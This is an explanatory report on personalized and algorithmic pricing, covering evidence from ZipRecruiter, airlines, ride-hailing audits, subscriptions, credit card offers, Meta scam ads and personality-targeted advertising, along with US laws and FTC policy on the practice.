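Businesses are a poor guide to households for several reasons. ZipRecruiter tended to quote higher prices to larger firms and to those that offered employee benefits, so the businesses willing to pay more tended to have more resources. This can be less true of households, which may pay more because they are in a hurry or make a mistake. An employer also has more reason than most shoppers to work out what a purchase is worth. ZipRecruiter's customers had good reason to describe themselves truthfully, because false answers would have brought them unsuitable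 job applicants, while a retailer often has to guess its customers' circumstances from their behavior. Finally, ZipRecruiter's managers expected no response from competitors, but a supermarket could not safely assume the same.

### Delta and Fetcherr

In the summer of 2025, Delta Air Lines' president, Glen Hauenstein, said the airline was using AI from the Israeli company Fetcherr on about 3% of its domestic routes. It hoped to reach about 20% by the end of the year, according to the travel site The Points Guy. Three Democratic senators wrote to Delta, warning that fares were likely to rise to each customer's personal "pain point" (Axios, 2025).

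Delta (2025) replied that no fare product it "has ever used, is testing or plans to use" sets individual prices from personal data. It wrote that Fetcherr's software uses pooled data to forecast demand for routes and flights, and recommends fares to Delta's analysts. It added that Fetcherr receives no personal information and that customers can compare fares without signing in. If this is accurate, Delta was automating its dynamic pricing, and the 20% target was for the share of its pricing that would involve AI, not the share of passengers who would get an individual price.

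The letter did not satisfy Delta's critics. Senator Gallego's office asked why Hauenstein had told investors that Delta wanted to "get you the right offer in your hand at the right time". Georgetown Law noted that Fetcherr had taken down a blog post about airline pricing, and that Delta had not said what data it did use. These are fair reasons to ask for more information, but they do not show that any passenger paid a personalized fare. Delta's denial was only the company's word. Researchers could begin to check it by having people with different travel histories, some signed in and some not, look up the same flight at the same time. They would also need to compare offers sent by email or through the app.

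### Uber and Lyft

Ride-hailing is harder to test because fares can change within seconds. In March and April 2026, Consumer Reports asked 174 volunteers to look up the same rides at nearly the same time. Its paper *Different Prices for the Same Ride* reports a median gap of 42.4% between the lowest and highest groups of prices across 30 routes. On one Atlanta route, 37 volunteers recorded a Lyft fare within the same minute. Before discounts, the fare was about $13 for some and $15 for others. After discounts, it ranged from $2.28 to $14.99.

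Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) denies any personalized pricing and attributes the fare differences to market conditions. A screenshot shows when it was taken, but the app may have requested the fare earlier. Phones side by side can also report slightly different locations, which changes the estimated route and pickup time. Uber also suggested that dozens of people checking one route could look like a surge in demand, though outside experts told Consumer Reports that so few people probably wouldn't have much effect in a large city. In the partial data Uber received, more than 80% of fares before discounts were within 5% of the median for their route.

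Consumer Reports did not control for the supply of drivers or for traffic, and it does not dispute the companies' statements that they don't personalize base fares. Its results are therefore weak evidence about whether personal data affects those fares.

Uber and Lyft both acknowledge that they use personal data to decide who gets discounts, and nearly half of the fares in the test came with an advertised saving. A discount that depends on data about the customer makes the final price personalized, even if everyone starts from the same base fare. An analysis by researchers at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, which Consumer Reports cites, found an advertised discount on 1.9% of Lyft rides in 2023 and on 21.25% in 2025. At Uber the share rose from 8.5% to 11.67%. These figures include any discounts that were open to everyone, so they don't show how common personalized discounts are.

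### How to detect a personalized price

To show that a price is based on personal data, an outsider has to rule out every other reason it might differ. Some prices are also hard to collect. ZipRecruiter showed its price only at the end of registration, so software could not easily gather quotes for different kinds of customers. Accounts that researchers create for a test lack the years of purchases that a real price might depend on. Volunteers' own accounts have that history, but they differ from one another in too many ways to tell which one mattered.

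The gap between the highest and lowest price is a poor measure of personalization because it tends to grow with the number of people who check the price. If fares varied purely at random, following a normal distribution with a mean of $20 and a standard deviation of $1, the gap would average about $2.30 among five riders and $4.50 among 50. The gap is also sensitive to errors. Consumer Reports first published a median gap of 49.8% for Uber and Lyft and later lowered it to 42.4%. Most or all of that drop came from removing five fares recorded by one volunteer, who had looked up rides reserved in advance.

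A better audit would start with identical accounts, change one characteristic in a random half, and compare the average prices of the two halves. Pairs of identical accounts, like those Hannak and colleagues used, would show how much prices vary for other reasons. The accounts should request prices at the same second and from the same location, and the auditor should repeat the test on different days and record the final price after any discount. Detecting a small effect also takes many accounts. If prices for identical accounts have a standard deviation of 5%, an audit needs about 100 accounts in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a 2% difference.

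Access to the company's records would make the work much easier. After Consumer Reports shared its anonymized data, Uber identified the volunteers and found that two of them had entered the wrong address. Uber's records could also help an auditor establish when each request arrived and what data went into the fare. The auditor could then rerun the same requests through the pricing system without the personal data and see which prices changed. But Christo Wilson, a computer scientist who has audited both companies' pricing for the city of San Francisco, told Consumer Reports that the companies do not allow independent audits. The FTC can order companies to provide information, but according to Groundwork Collaborative, the Trump administration shelved the agency's study.

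### Prevalence and who pays more

Dubé and Misra wrote in 2022 that nobody knew how widespread personalized pricing was and that few examples had come to light. They suggest that sellers may have seen little to gain. Shiller, for example, had estimated that Netflix could raise its profits by only 0.8% by tailoring prices to demographics alone. The gain at ZipRecruiter was much larger, so better prediction could make the practice more attractive.

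A New York law requires sellers to disclose personalized prices, and TechSpot reported that some shoppers saw the notice during the 2025 Black Friday sales. Counting the sellers that display the notice could give a rough lower limit on how many personalize prices in New York, assuming that those sellers really do so. The count would not show who pays more, because shoppers cannot tell from the notice whether their data raised or lowered the price.

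Both sides of the political debate nevertheless make confident claims about who pays more. CCIA argues that personalized pricing mostly means discounts for price-sensitive customers, who are often poorer. Owens (2026), the director of Groundwork Collaborative, told a Senate subcommittee that the practice was "driving up costs for everyday necessities". The Instacart tests don't support that claim, since they showed no link between prices and personal characteristics. The ZipRecruiter experiment partly supports CCIA's argument, because smaller firms tended to get lower prices, but customers as a group were still worse off.

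There is some evidence that disadvantaged groups can pay more. Dubé and Misra cite a 2004 study by List, which found that sports card dealers used a buyer's minority status to estimate what the buyer would pay. Consumer Reports mentions a Chicago study that found higher Uber and Lyft fares for trips connected with poorer and nonwhite neighborhoods. Lyft called that study deeply flawed. Even if its results are right, the fares could reflect the trip's location rather than data about the rider.

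Loyal customers may also pay more than people a company is trying to attract or win back. Uber and Lyft say they offer discounts to new riders and to people who have not used the app for a while. One of the FTC's hypothetical examples is a pharmacy that leaves its regular customers out of a promotion because they are likely to buy anyway. Such discounts raise what loyal customers pay only if the company would otherwise charge a lower full price.

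## Do firms target people's mistakes?

A company can profit from customers' mistakes without knowing who makes them. A gym that automatically bills every member makes money from people who have stopped coming, even if it keeps no attendance records. A bank may know which customers overdraw by mistake and still give everyone the same terms. The video service in the free-trial example predicted which customers would forget to cancel and made the offer only to them. Profiting from mistakes, identifying who is likely to make them, and targeting those people each need separate evidence.

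### Subscriptions that people forget to cancel

Payment card replacements provide good evidence that sellers profit when customers forget about their subscriptions. When a card expires or goes missing, the customer usually has to give the seller the new card's details, so doing nothing ends a subscription instead of renewing it. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) compared the months when customers changed cards with other months. They used a large US card network's records for ten big subscription services, which they had agreed not to name. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions whose owners got a new card 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up.

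About 2% of the original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8% in each of two months around a card replacement. Some may have moved the subscription to another card, which would look like a cancellation in these data. But spending on groceries and gas with the new card soon returned to its old level, so people generally kept using the account.

To estimate what this is worth to sellers, Einav and colleagues modeled a subscriber whose monthly benefit from the service drifts up or down. An attentive subscriber cancels when the benefit falls below the price. In most months, subscribers have only some chance of being attentive, and otherwise the payment goes through. When the card changes, every subscriber has to decide whether to continue. More of them leave at that point if more have been paying for something they no longer want, so the researchers could use the size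 of the drop to estimate how often subscribers are attentive. The average estimate was an 18% chance each month, or about once every five or six months.

In a simulation of ten years of payments, subscribers' inattention raised revenue by 87% on average. The increase ranged from 14% at one service to 230% at another. Subscribers to the second service stayed for an average of 14.2 months, but would have left after 3.9 months if they had always paid attention.

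The data fit another explanation nearly as well, in which people notice the charge but find canceling too much trouble. Under that assumption, the average gain in revenue is 120%. Einav and colleagues think inattention matters more, but they call the evidence circumstantial. The difference matters because a person who decides canceling isn't worth the trouble hasn't necessarily made a mistake, though the seller may have made canceling difficult.

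Both estimates probably overstate what sellers gain, because they assume that the same people would have signed up at the same prices. Einav and colleagues cite an experiment at a European newspaper in which fewer people subscribed when the subscription would renew automatically, so some customers foresee their own inertia. Strulov-Shlain, who worked on that experiment, wrote in a *Discussion* of the card study that much of sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be their customers, but that it is "unclear just how bad" this is.

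Store credit cards may work in a similar way. At several large US retailers, revenue from credit card partnerships exceeds total operating income. In *Behavioral Cross-Selling*, Robinson, Russel and Shi (2025) propose that such firms use their contact with shoppers to sell them products that make money from forgetfulness. In their credit bureau data, store cards held 17% of balances but accounted for 45% of missed minimum payments, which trigger late fees. That is about four times as many missed payments per dollar owed as on other cards. Store cards' smaller balances could explain part of the gap, and people may also forget a bill more easily when they seldom use the card.

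### Predicting who will forget

Some data that companies hold can predict these mistakes. Einav and colleagues looked separately at the 1.4% of cardholders who had ever used their card to borrow cash, an expensive kind of loan that economists treat as a sign of low financial sophistication. These people were less attentive to their subscriptions. The ratio of a seller's actual revenue to what it would earn from fully attentive customers was on average 75% larger for them than for other cardholders. The demographics of a cardholder's neighborhood made no meaningful difference.

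A video service can see whether a customer still watches anything, although it ordinarily cannot see cash advances, as a card network can. Einav and colleagues suggest that regulators could require sellers of digital goods to have customers actively renew accounts that have been dormant for some time. This would work only if sellers can identify those accounts. An insurer can likewise see who renews every year without asking for a better price, and the United Kingdom now restricts insurers' ability to charge loyal customers more than new ones.

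A firm that has a useful predictor may not use it. The card records contain no internal documents or marketing plans, so they cannot show whether any of the ten services identified its forgetful customers or made them special offers.

### Credit card offers by mail

Evidence from credit card mailings comes closer to showing that companies aim bad terms at people who are likely to overlook them. In *Do credit card companies screen for behavioural biases?*, Ru and Schoar (2020) studied offers that a panel of more than 4,000 US households collected each month for the market research firm Mintel. Their main analysis covers about 850,000 offers from 1999 to 2007, before the financial crisis and a 2009 law on credit cards. The results were similar when they included offers through 2016. They used software to extract the terms from scanned letters and record where each term appeared and in what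 type size.

In most letters, issuers put the unattractive terms where readers were likely to miss them. Only 6% of letters mentioned the late fee on the envelope or first page, while about 90% of those offering a 0% introductory interest rate mentioned that rate there.

Ru and Schoar then compared households by education, which they used as a proxy for financial knowledge, holding income, age and other characteristics constant. Less-educated households received more offers with low introductory rates and high later fees. Households whose head had a graduate degree were 4.8 percentage points less likely to get a low introductory rate than those whose head had not finished high school, against an average of 44%. Their offers had late fees $0.65 lower and over-limit fees $1.18 lower, but tended to charge more up front through higher annual fees.

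Low rates now and high fees later could also suit someone who is short of money and understands the terms. Ru and Schoar argue that an issuer looking for such customers would display those terms clearly. But letters to less-educated households were more likely to mention the late fee only on the back pages. Their language was also simpler on the front and more complex on the back, the reverse of the pattern in letters to educated households.

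Income and credit data also suggest that these offers were not meant for people short of money, since such offers should have gone mostly to people with low incomes and poor credit. Among people with the same education, those with higher incomes received offers with higher late fees, and those with better credit scores received more offers that relied on later fees. Less-educated households also got more offers that were worse in every respect than another offer from the same bank in the same period. It is hard to see why a well-informed customer would want one.

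Ru and Schoar also examined how offers changed when states raised unemployment benefits. Issuers that attract customers who don't understand what a loan will cost risk not being repaid. Higher benefits reduce that risk because people who lose their jobs can keep paying for longer. After an increase, the share of offers with low introductory rates rose by 18.9% and late fees rose by 2.7%. Issuers also moved more of the fees to the back pages. These changes were larger for less-educated households, which suggests that issuers had previously limited these practices because they feared default.

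The case for targeting is fairly strong, but the average differences in fees are small. The $0.65 difference is 2% of the average late fee. The study also covers offers, not the customers who accepted them, so it cannot show how much anyone lost. Education imperfectly predicts who will pay late by mistake. Banks can buy mailing lists with the same household traits that Mintel records, so they could have targeted these letters deliberately. But an issuer could also have tested several letters and kept sending each kind of household the one that earned the most, without asking why it worked.

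A card's terms can also help sort customers. In an earlier version of the paper, Ru and Schoar found that among offers to the same type of borrower, cards with low introductory rates had higher later fees. These cards appeal most to people who don't expect to pay the fees, including those who are wrong about it. Economists call it screening when a company designs an offer that appeals to a certain kind of customer without needing to know in advance who those customers are. A bank that can recognize them has a further reason to raise its later fees, as Heidhues and Kőszegi showed with their model of overdrafts.

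### Scam advertising on Meta's platforms

A company can direct harmful offers to susceptible people online without anyone planning it. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about scam advertising. According to the documents, users who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them because Meta's system tries to match ads to each user's interests.

According to the documents, Meta showed about 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud and earned about $7 billion a year from them. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It banned advertisers only if its software calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold more for their ads.

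Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents "present a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% over 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. None of the replies Reuters printed deals with what happens to users who click.

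The effect on those users follows from how ad platforms choose what to show. Ads compete in an auction, and the platform typically ranks them by the advertiser's bid per click multiplied by the predicted chance of a click, with some adjustment for quality. In an invented example, a shoe shop and a fraudulent investment scheme each bid $1 per click. If a typical user has a 1% chance of clicking on the shoe ad and a 0.5% chance of clicking on the scheme's ad, a thousand showings are worth $10 for the shoes and $5 for the scheme, so the platform shows that user the shoe ad.

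Another user once clicked on a similar scheme, so the system estimates a 3% chance that this user will click on this one. That makes the scheme worth $30 per thousand showings, and it beats the shoe ad. Another click will raise the estimate further. The system predicts clicks, and people who have clicked on one scam are more likely to click on the next. It does not measure gullibility, and its designers may never have thought about scams.

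Charging suspected scammers more may protect less susceptible users but not this one. If the platform counts only half of the scheme's bid, the scheme is still worth $15 per thousand showings for someone with a 3% chance of clicking, so it still wins. For someone with a 1.5% chance, its value falls from $15 to $7.50, and the shoe ad takes its place. The penalty can still reduce the total harm, and Stone said that reports of scams fell after Meta introduced its version.

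The lack of a plan is a weaker excuse once a company's staff know about the effect. At Meta, somebody had described it in writing, and managers were weighing action on scams in general against the revenue Meta would lose. In the first half of 2025, according to the documents, Meta did not allow the team that vetted advertisers to take steps that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue. Stone said this was not a hard limit. Fortune (2025), covering a later Reuters investigation, describes an internal exchange about whether Meta would penalize high-spending Chinese partners that ran scams. The answer was reportedly "No," because of the "high revenue impact." Stone said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told the teams working on scams to redouble their efforts worldwide.

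If Reuters has described the documents fairly, they show that Meta knew it had a problem with scam ads and tolerated some of it to protect revenue, but not that Meta set out to find victims for scammers. Reuters also gives no figure for how many more scam ads a user sees after clicking on one.

### Advertisements matched to personality

An advertiser can also fit its message to a person's psychology on purpose. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments that tested whether this works, using ads that reached about 3.7 million people, mostly on Facebook. Facebook let advertisers select people by the pages they had "liked", but not by personality. Matz and colleagues therefore used a database of users' likes and their answers to a personality questionnaire to find which likes went with which traits.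 Liking the science fiction series *Stargate*, for example, went with introversion.

In the first experiment, researchers showed women ads for a beauty retailer designed for either extraverts or introverts. The second advertised a crossword app to people who were high or low in openness, the tendency to prefer novelty over convention. The third promoted a puzzle game to an audience already known to be introverted, and compared the company's usual energetic ad with one that suggested winding down after a hard day. The table shows how many people bought the product or installed the app for every 100,000 the ads reached.

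| Product | Ad not matched to personality | Matched ad | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 10 | 15 | 54% |
| Crossword app | 507 | 661 | 31% |
| Puzzle game | 324 | 374 | 15% |

Matching also increased clicks by 38% for the crossword app and 30% for the game, but had no effect on clicks for the beauty products. In the crossword experiment, the increase in installs came mainly from people low in openness. Among those high in openness, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

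Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected that these were not true randomized experiments. The researchers chose an audience for each ad, but Facebook's software selected which members of that audience saw it, favoring people who were likely to respond. Those who saw the matched ad may therefore have differed from those who saw the mismatched one. The group sizes give some reason for concern, because 18,210 people low in openness saw the matched ad in the crossword experiment and only 8,926 saw the mismatched one, while a coin toss for each person would have produced nearly equal groups.

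In their *Reply to Eckles et al.*, Matz and colleagues accepted that such software can threaten the validity of field studies, but argued that it was unlikely to explain their results. The beauty experiment gives them some support, because each ad sold more to the audience it was designed for. To produce that pattern, the software would have had to find better customers for both matched combinations, not just for one of the ads. That is possible, because the software can learn separately how each audience responds to each ad, but it is less likely. Sharp and colleagues went further and argued that the original results refuted the effectiveness of psychological targeting. Matz and colleagues (2018) disputed this in *Reply to Sharp et al.*

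Studies avoid the problem with Facebook's software when researchers decide who sees each ad. One such study, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), used real political ads from the United Kingdom. Ads that matched a participant's personality kept their persuasive advantage even when a pop-up warned the participant that they might be targeted. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), which tested AI-written messages, people who were more extraverted said they would pay more for an iPhone after seeing an ad written for extraverts.

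These results show that a model of someone's personality can make an ad somewhat more persuasive, but not that it leads people into mistakes. Introversion is not an error of judgment, and an introvert may be happy with a puzzle game that helps them relax. Matz and colleagues deliberately chose uncontroversial products. They warned that a casino could aim ads at people with traits linked to pathological gambling, but did not test this.

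### How strong is the evidence?

There is strong evidence that firms profit from people's mistakes. Subscriptions drop sharply at all ten services when payment cards change. However, the estimated gain in revenue depends on the model, and some of it may come from the trouble of canceling rather than from mistakes.

There is moderate evidence that firms know which people make mistakes. Many have data that would help predict these mistakes, and Meta's staff knew that people who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them. The evidence does not include a seller's own record of which customers it expects will forget or misunderstand.

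There is moderate evidence that credit card companies aimed mailed offers at people who tend to make mistakes, most of it from before 2008, and weak evidence that online sellers do so today. Meta's system appears to send scam ads to people who have already responded to one, but this is an effect of predicting clicks, and nobody outside the company has measured it. An experiment inside a company would give stronger evidence if it compared the offers the company's software made to forgetful customers and to otherwise similar attentive ones, then tracked what each group paid.

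## What do US laws on personalized pricing forbid?

Congress has not given the FTC the power to ban personalized prices outright. The agency relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general prohibition on unfair or deceptive business practices. Since 2025, several states and cities have passed laws on personalized pricing. Some require a notice next to a personalized price, and others forbid certain sellers from charging one.

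A practice is deceptive under Section 5 if it involves a claim or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and to affect what that consumer does. An unfair practice is one that does consumers substantial injury, or is likely to, when they have no reasonable way to avoid it and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

A higher price is hard to challenge under either test if the seller explains it openly. If the florist tells a buyer that a $40 bouquet costs $50 tonight because of the quarrel, the florist deceives nobody. The extra $10 may count as an injury, but the buyer can avoid it by going to another shop. Even if there were no other shop, the FTC would have to show that the benefits of such prices do not outweigh the harm, and their net economic effect can be positive or negative. A florist who quotes $50 without explanation has a weaker defense,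 because the buyer will assume that everyone pays $50 and see no reason to look elsewhere.

The free trial for forgetful customers is harder to challenge. The FTC also enforces the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires subscription sellers to disclose all material terms clearly and get the customer's express consent before charging. The video service does both. The FTC could argue that the service left out a material fact by not saying why it chose this customer, but neither requirement deals directly with how a seller chooses who gets an offer.

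### The FTC's draft policy

In August 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft, the *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). According to the draft, people in most shops reasonably assume that anyone else there at the same time would see the same price. Where people assume this, the FTC considers personalizing a price without telling them likely to be illegal. Shoppers who don't know about the practice cannot protect themselves by browsing privately, trying a shop with uniform prices or deciding not to buy.

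The FTC uses similar reasoning to argue that a hidden personalized price can be unfair. A higher price can be a substantial injury, and concealment makes it hard to avoid. A seller could provide any benefits of personalized pricing without hiding it. The FTC therefore has to weigh only the benefits of secrecy, and doesn't have to prove that personalized pricing does more harm than good overall.

Under the draft, a seller should tell customers that the price is personalized, on what basis, and with what types of data. It would probably be enough to say that the price reflects their estimated willingness to pay, based on earlier purchases through the same account, but calling the price "specially selected" would not be enough.

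The FTC's examples include a grocer that charges more for milk because its data show several children in the household, a hotel that infers a guest is traveling to a funeral, and a ride-hailing company that raises the fare to a medical facility for someone who appears to have a life-threatening condition. Disclosing the reason for the higher fare would do little to help that patient, who still has to get to the hospital. In a footnote, the FTC declined to take a position on whether some personalized prices are unfair even when the seller discloses everything.

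The policy also depends on consumers' expectations, which may change. The FTC accepts that insurance and loan prices necessarily differ from person to person. If personalized prices became equally familiar in supermarkets, a shop that didn't disclose them would mislead fewer people, which could weaken the case that it was acting deceptively.

Andrew Ferguson, who voted against publishing the staff summaries in January 2025, now chairs the FTC. He said in the agency's announcement of the draft statement that businesses that don't explain how they use personal data to set a price may be breaking the law. The comment period ended in September, and the statement was apparently still a draft in early December 2026. Even a final version would not bind the FTC or the public, and the agency would have to prove a violation of existing law in each case.

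The FTC is also collecting evidence again. In October, it ordered nine companies to provide information about personalized prices and pay (FTC, 2026). The companies include major airlines, Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, as Smalley (2026) reported in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*.

### New York's notice

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act has been in force since November 10, 2025. When a seller uses an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set a price, it must display this notice with the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The law applies to almost any business that sells to consumers in New York. Personal data means anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device.

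Insurers, some financial institutions and certain discounts for existing subscribers are exempt. A ride-hailing company also does not have to show the notice when it uses a passenger's location to calculate a fare from distance and time. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and must first send the seller a letter with a deadline for fixing the problem. If the seller does not comply, a court can impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

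The disclosure required by New York's law has the same wording whether the data raised or lowered the price, and it doesn't include the basis for the price or the type of data used. A seller could therefore comply with the law and still disclose less than the FTC's draft calls for.

The National Retail Federation, a trade association, challenged the law under the First Amendment in July 2025, before it took effect. The amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. In its *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026), the federation argues that the notice makes retailers give two false impressions. One is that they have used sensitive information such as income or health, when they may know only that a customer belongs to a loyalty club or has put something in an online cart. The other is that they routinely use the data to raise prices,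 when they use it to lower prices through coupons and promotions.

Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case on October 8, 2025. His opinion, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025), depended largely on which legal test applied. A law that restricts commercial speech must directly advance a substantial government interest without being overly restrictive. A law that makes sellers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they offer faces an easier test, which comes from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*. The disclosure must be reasonably related to the state's interest and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

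Rakoff applied the easier test. He considered the notice factual because a seller has to display it only when it is true. The retailers cited a case in which another court objected to a warning that a chemical was "known" to cause cancer, because ordinary consumers would not understand the word's legal meaning. Rakoff replied that the retailers had identified no similarly misleading word in New York's notice. He called their predictions about shoppers' reactions "entirely speculative".

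Rakoff also rejected the argument that public debate about algorithms made the notice controversial. The notice only describes what the seller does, and the seller is free to add its own view. For example, a shop could add that it took $2 off because the customer was a member. He found the requirement justified because consumers would not otherwise know that their data had affected the price.

On appeal, the federation argues that Rakoff decided disputed facts without waiting for evidence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and the Washington Legal Foundation support the federation. *WLF Asks Second Circuit to Strike Down Algorithm-Phobic New York Disclaimer Law* (2026) compares the notice to a cigarette warning. The privacy group EPIC (2026) supports the state. The appeal was apparently still pending in early December 2026.

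### Does a notice change what people buy?

Limited experimental evidence suggests that a notice may have less effect than either side expects. In the OECD's laboratory experiment, disclosures had no significant effect on what participants bought, perhaps because they did little to help people recognize a personalized price. If shoppers respond to New York's notice in the same way, it will drive away few customers and save shoppers little money. But the experiment took place before New York chose its wording, and shoppers spending their own money may be more attentive.

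The FTC's draft cites a 2020 study by Priester and colleagues, which found that people consider prices tailored to individuals less fair than prices set for broader groups. This is evidence about attitudes, and a shopper who resents a price may still pay it, especially if comparing shops takes time or the notice appears everywhere.

How much a notice could help also depends on why the price is harmful. If Ann pays $45 for something that would otherwise cost $30, a notice might prompt her to look for a cheaper seller. If Ben is willing to pay $30 for something worth only $5 to him, a notice would do little, because he would learn that the seller had used his data but not that he was mistaken about the product.

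### The bans

Since April 2026, Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey have enacted bans on personalized pricing that cover only some sellers or goods. New York's legislature and the New York City Council have passed broader bans. Seattle enacted a similar ban in October, according to Smalley. *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the state laws as of early September. The table below draws on that summary and adds later information on New York.

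| Law | Status | Sellers and goods | What it forbids | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, HB 895 | In force since October 1, 2026 | Food retailers with stores of at least 15,000 square feet, and food delivery services; only food exempt from sales tax | Using personal data to set a higher price for an individual consumer | Certain promotions and retention offers, loyalty programs, subscriptions, and differences due to cost, supply or demand |
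| Connecticut, Public Act 26-130 | Takes effect July 1, 2027 | Retail sellers and third-party delivery services | Customized prices for a person or group that depend partly on personal data | Specified discounts, loyalty programs, offers to win or keep customers, and justifiable cost or market differences |
| New Jersey, Fair Price Protection Act | Takes effect August 1, 2027 | Anyone selling groceries, including household and beauty products | Setting or varying prices using personal data | Discounts with public criteria for everyone who qualifies, qualifying loyalty discounts, and some cost differences |
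| New York State, One Fair Price Act | Legislature passed it on June 4, 2026; awaiting the governor | Businesses generally, with exceptions for insurance and some credit pricing | Algorithmic prices that use personal data to charge people different amounts for the same thing | Discounts with disclosed criteria for everyone who qualifies, including loyalty programs |
| New York City | Council passed it on November 12, 2026, by 44 votes to 5 | Retailers and other businesses | Using personal data to charge people different amounts for the same product | "Bona fide" discounts, including loyalty programs and discounts for students and veterans |

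New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has until December 31, 2026, to act on the One Fair Price Act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. She had apparently neither signed nor vetoed it by early December. A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it in the next session, and Smalley reports that advocates fear Hochul will weaken this one. If the bill becomes law, it will take effect 180 days later and replace the 2025 notice requirement.

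The bill would go well beyond Section 5. A florist whose software charged $50 because of the quarrel would break the law even if a sign in the shop explained the price. But a florist who heard about the quarrel and raised the price by hand would not, because the ban covers only prices set at least partly by an algorithm. The bill would also forbid businesses to collect or share personal data in order to set such prices. Investigators could then look for evidence in a company's records as well as its prices, though the company may say it collected the data for another reason.

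Under the bill, businesses could still use software to change prices for everyone at once, but those whose prices can change more than once a day would have to disclose this and explain what the changes depend on. Confusingly, Maryland's law uses "dynamic pricing" to mean prices that depend on a person's data. Price tests like Instacart's probably fall outside the bans, since they assign higher prices at random.

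Maryland's ban is the narrowest. An earlier version would have prohibited using personal data to raise prices for a "group of consumers", but the final text refers to a single consumer. If a supermarket's software charges 500 households it labels as wealthy an extra $1, the supermarket may argue it has not set a price for any one of them. Connecticut's and New Jersey's laws expressly cover groups.

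Connecticut will generally require businesses outside its retail ban that use personal data to price online sales to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", unless the price is discounted or is a genuine market price. This deals with the retailers' complaint that New York's notice treats discounts like surcharges. But a price can only be increased relative to another price, and a company that calculates a separate price for every customer may have no ordinary price to use for comparison.

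The penalties vary. Maryland must give sellers 45 days to correct a violation and cannot penalize those that do. New York City would be able to fine a business up to $1,000 per violation. In New Jersey, remedies may include triple damages. Under the One Fair Price Act, a first violation could cost a business up to $5,000 and each later one up to $20,000, or the profit from the violation if that is larger.

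New York legislators dropped a provision that would have let shoppers sue under the One Fair Price Act, and Maryland's law also rules out private lawsuits. Shoppers would have trouble proving a case even if they could sue, because they rarely see what others pay. But without private suits, enforcement depends on how thoroughly the attorneys general examine companies' records.

### Loyalty discounts and coupons

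A seller can often turn a surcharge into a discount without changing what anybody pays. Suppose a large Maryland supermarket sells milk for $4 and predicts that a family with small children would pay $5. Maryland law forbids the store from using that prediction to charge the family an extra $1. But the store could raise the listed price to $5 and send a $1 coupon to all its other customers. The family would still pay $5 and everyone else $4. Whether this is legal would depend on how a court reads Maryland's exception for promotions.

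New Jersey's law and the One Fair Price Act make it much harder to disguise a higher price for some customers as a discount for everyone else. Sellers must publicly disclose a discount's conditions and give the discount to everyone who meets them. A supermarket that wanted to charge parents of small children $1 more for milk would have to announce a $1 discount for people without small children, which few supermarkets would want to do.

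Each of the bans should allow an ordinary loyalty discount, such as $1 off a $12 bag of coffee for every member of a grocer's free program, if the grocer discloses the discount. The federation's complaint suggests that New York's current law could still require its notice if an algorithm applies the discount using membership data.

Suppose the grocer's website emails a coupon for $3 off to a shopper who has left the coffee in the cart for a day, while shoppers who buy it at once pay $12. New York's current law would probably require the grocer to include the notice with the offer. Maryland's ban would probably allow the coupon as a promotion, and Connecticut's has an exception for offers meant to win or keep customers, but whether the coupon qualifies in either state depends on the details of the exception.

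New Jersey would probably forbid the coupon unless the grocer published the rule and applied it to everyone. Once the rule was public, many shoppers would leave coffee in their carts for a day to get the coupon, so the grocer would gain little from it. The One Fair Price Act would have a similar effect. The law firm Loeb & Loeb writes in *One Fair Price Act* that a discount under the act may not depend on a consumer's individualized surveillance data. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, thinks sellers may sometimes be able to use a customer's history with them.

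Banning such coupons would not necessarily help shoppers. If the hesitant shopper would otherwise go without the coffee, and judges its value correctly, the coupon may leave them better off at no cost to other customers. But if the grocer had to raise the listed price from $9 to $12 to offer the coupon, the hesitant shopper would pay the same as before and everyone else would pay $3 more. To tell these cases apart, a regulator would need to know what the listed price would have been without the coupons.

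### Arguments over the bans

Retailers say that they use personal data mostly to offer discounts, and that these discounts lower prices overall. As Rakoff noted, average prices can fall while some customers pay more. Still, broad bans may remove discounts that benefit people who would otherwise not buy, and strict conditions may discourage sellers from offering individual discounts, some of which would have gone to poorer customers.

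Many advocates consider personalized pricing wrong even when some people save money. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that buyers have traditionally had the advantage of anonymity when a seller sets the price. He finds it "viscerally offensive" for sellers to size people up. This objection does not depend on who pays more, so economic studies cannot settle it. It applies to the florist's openly explained $50 price as much as to a hidden one.

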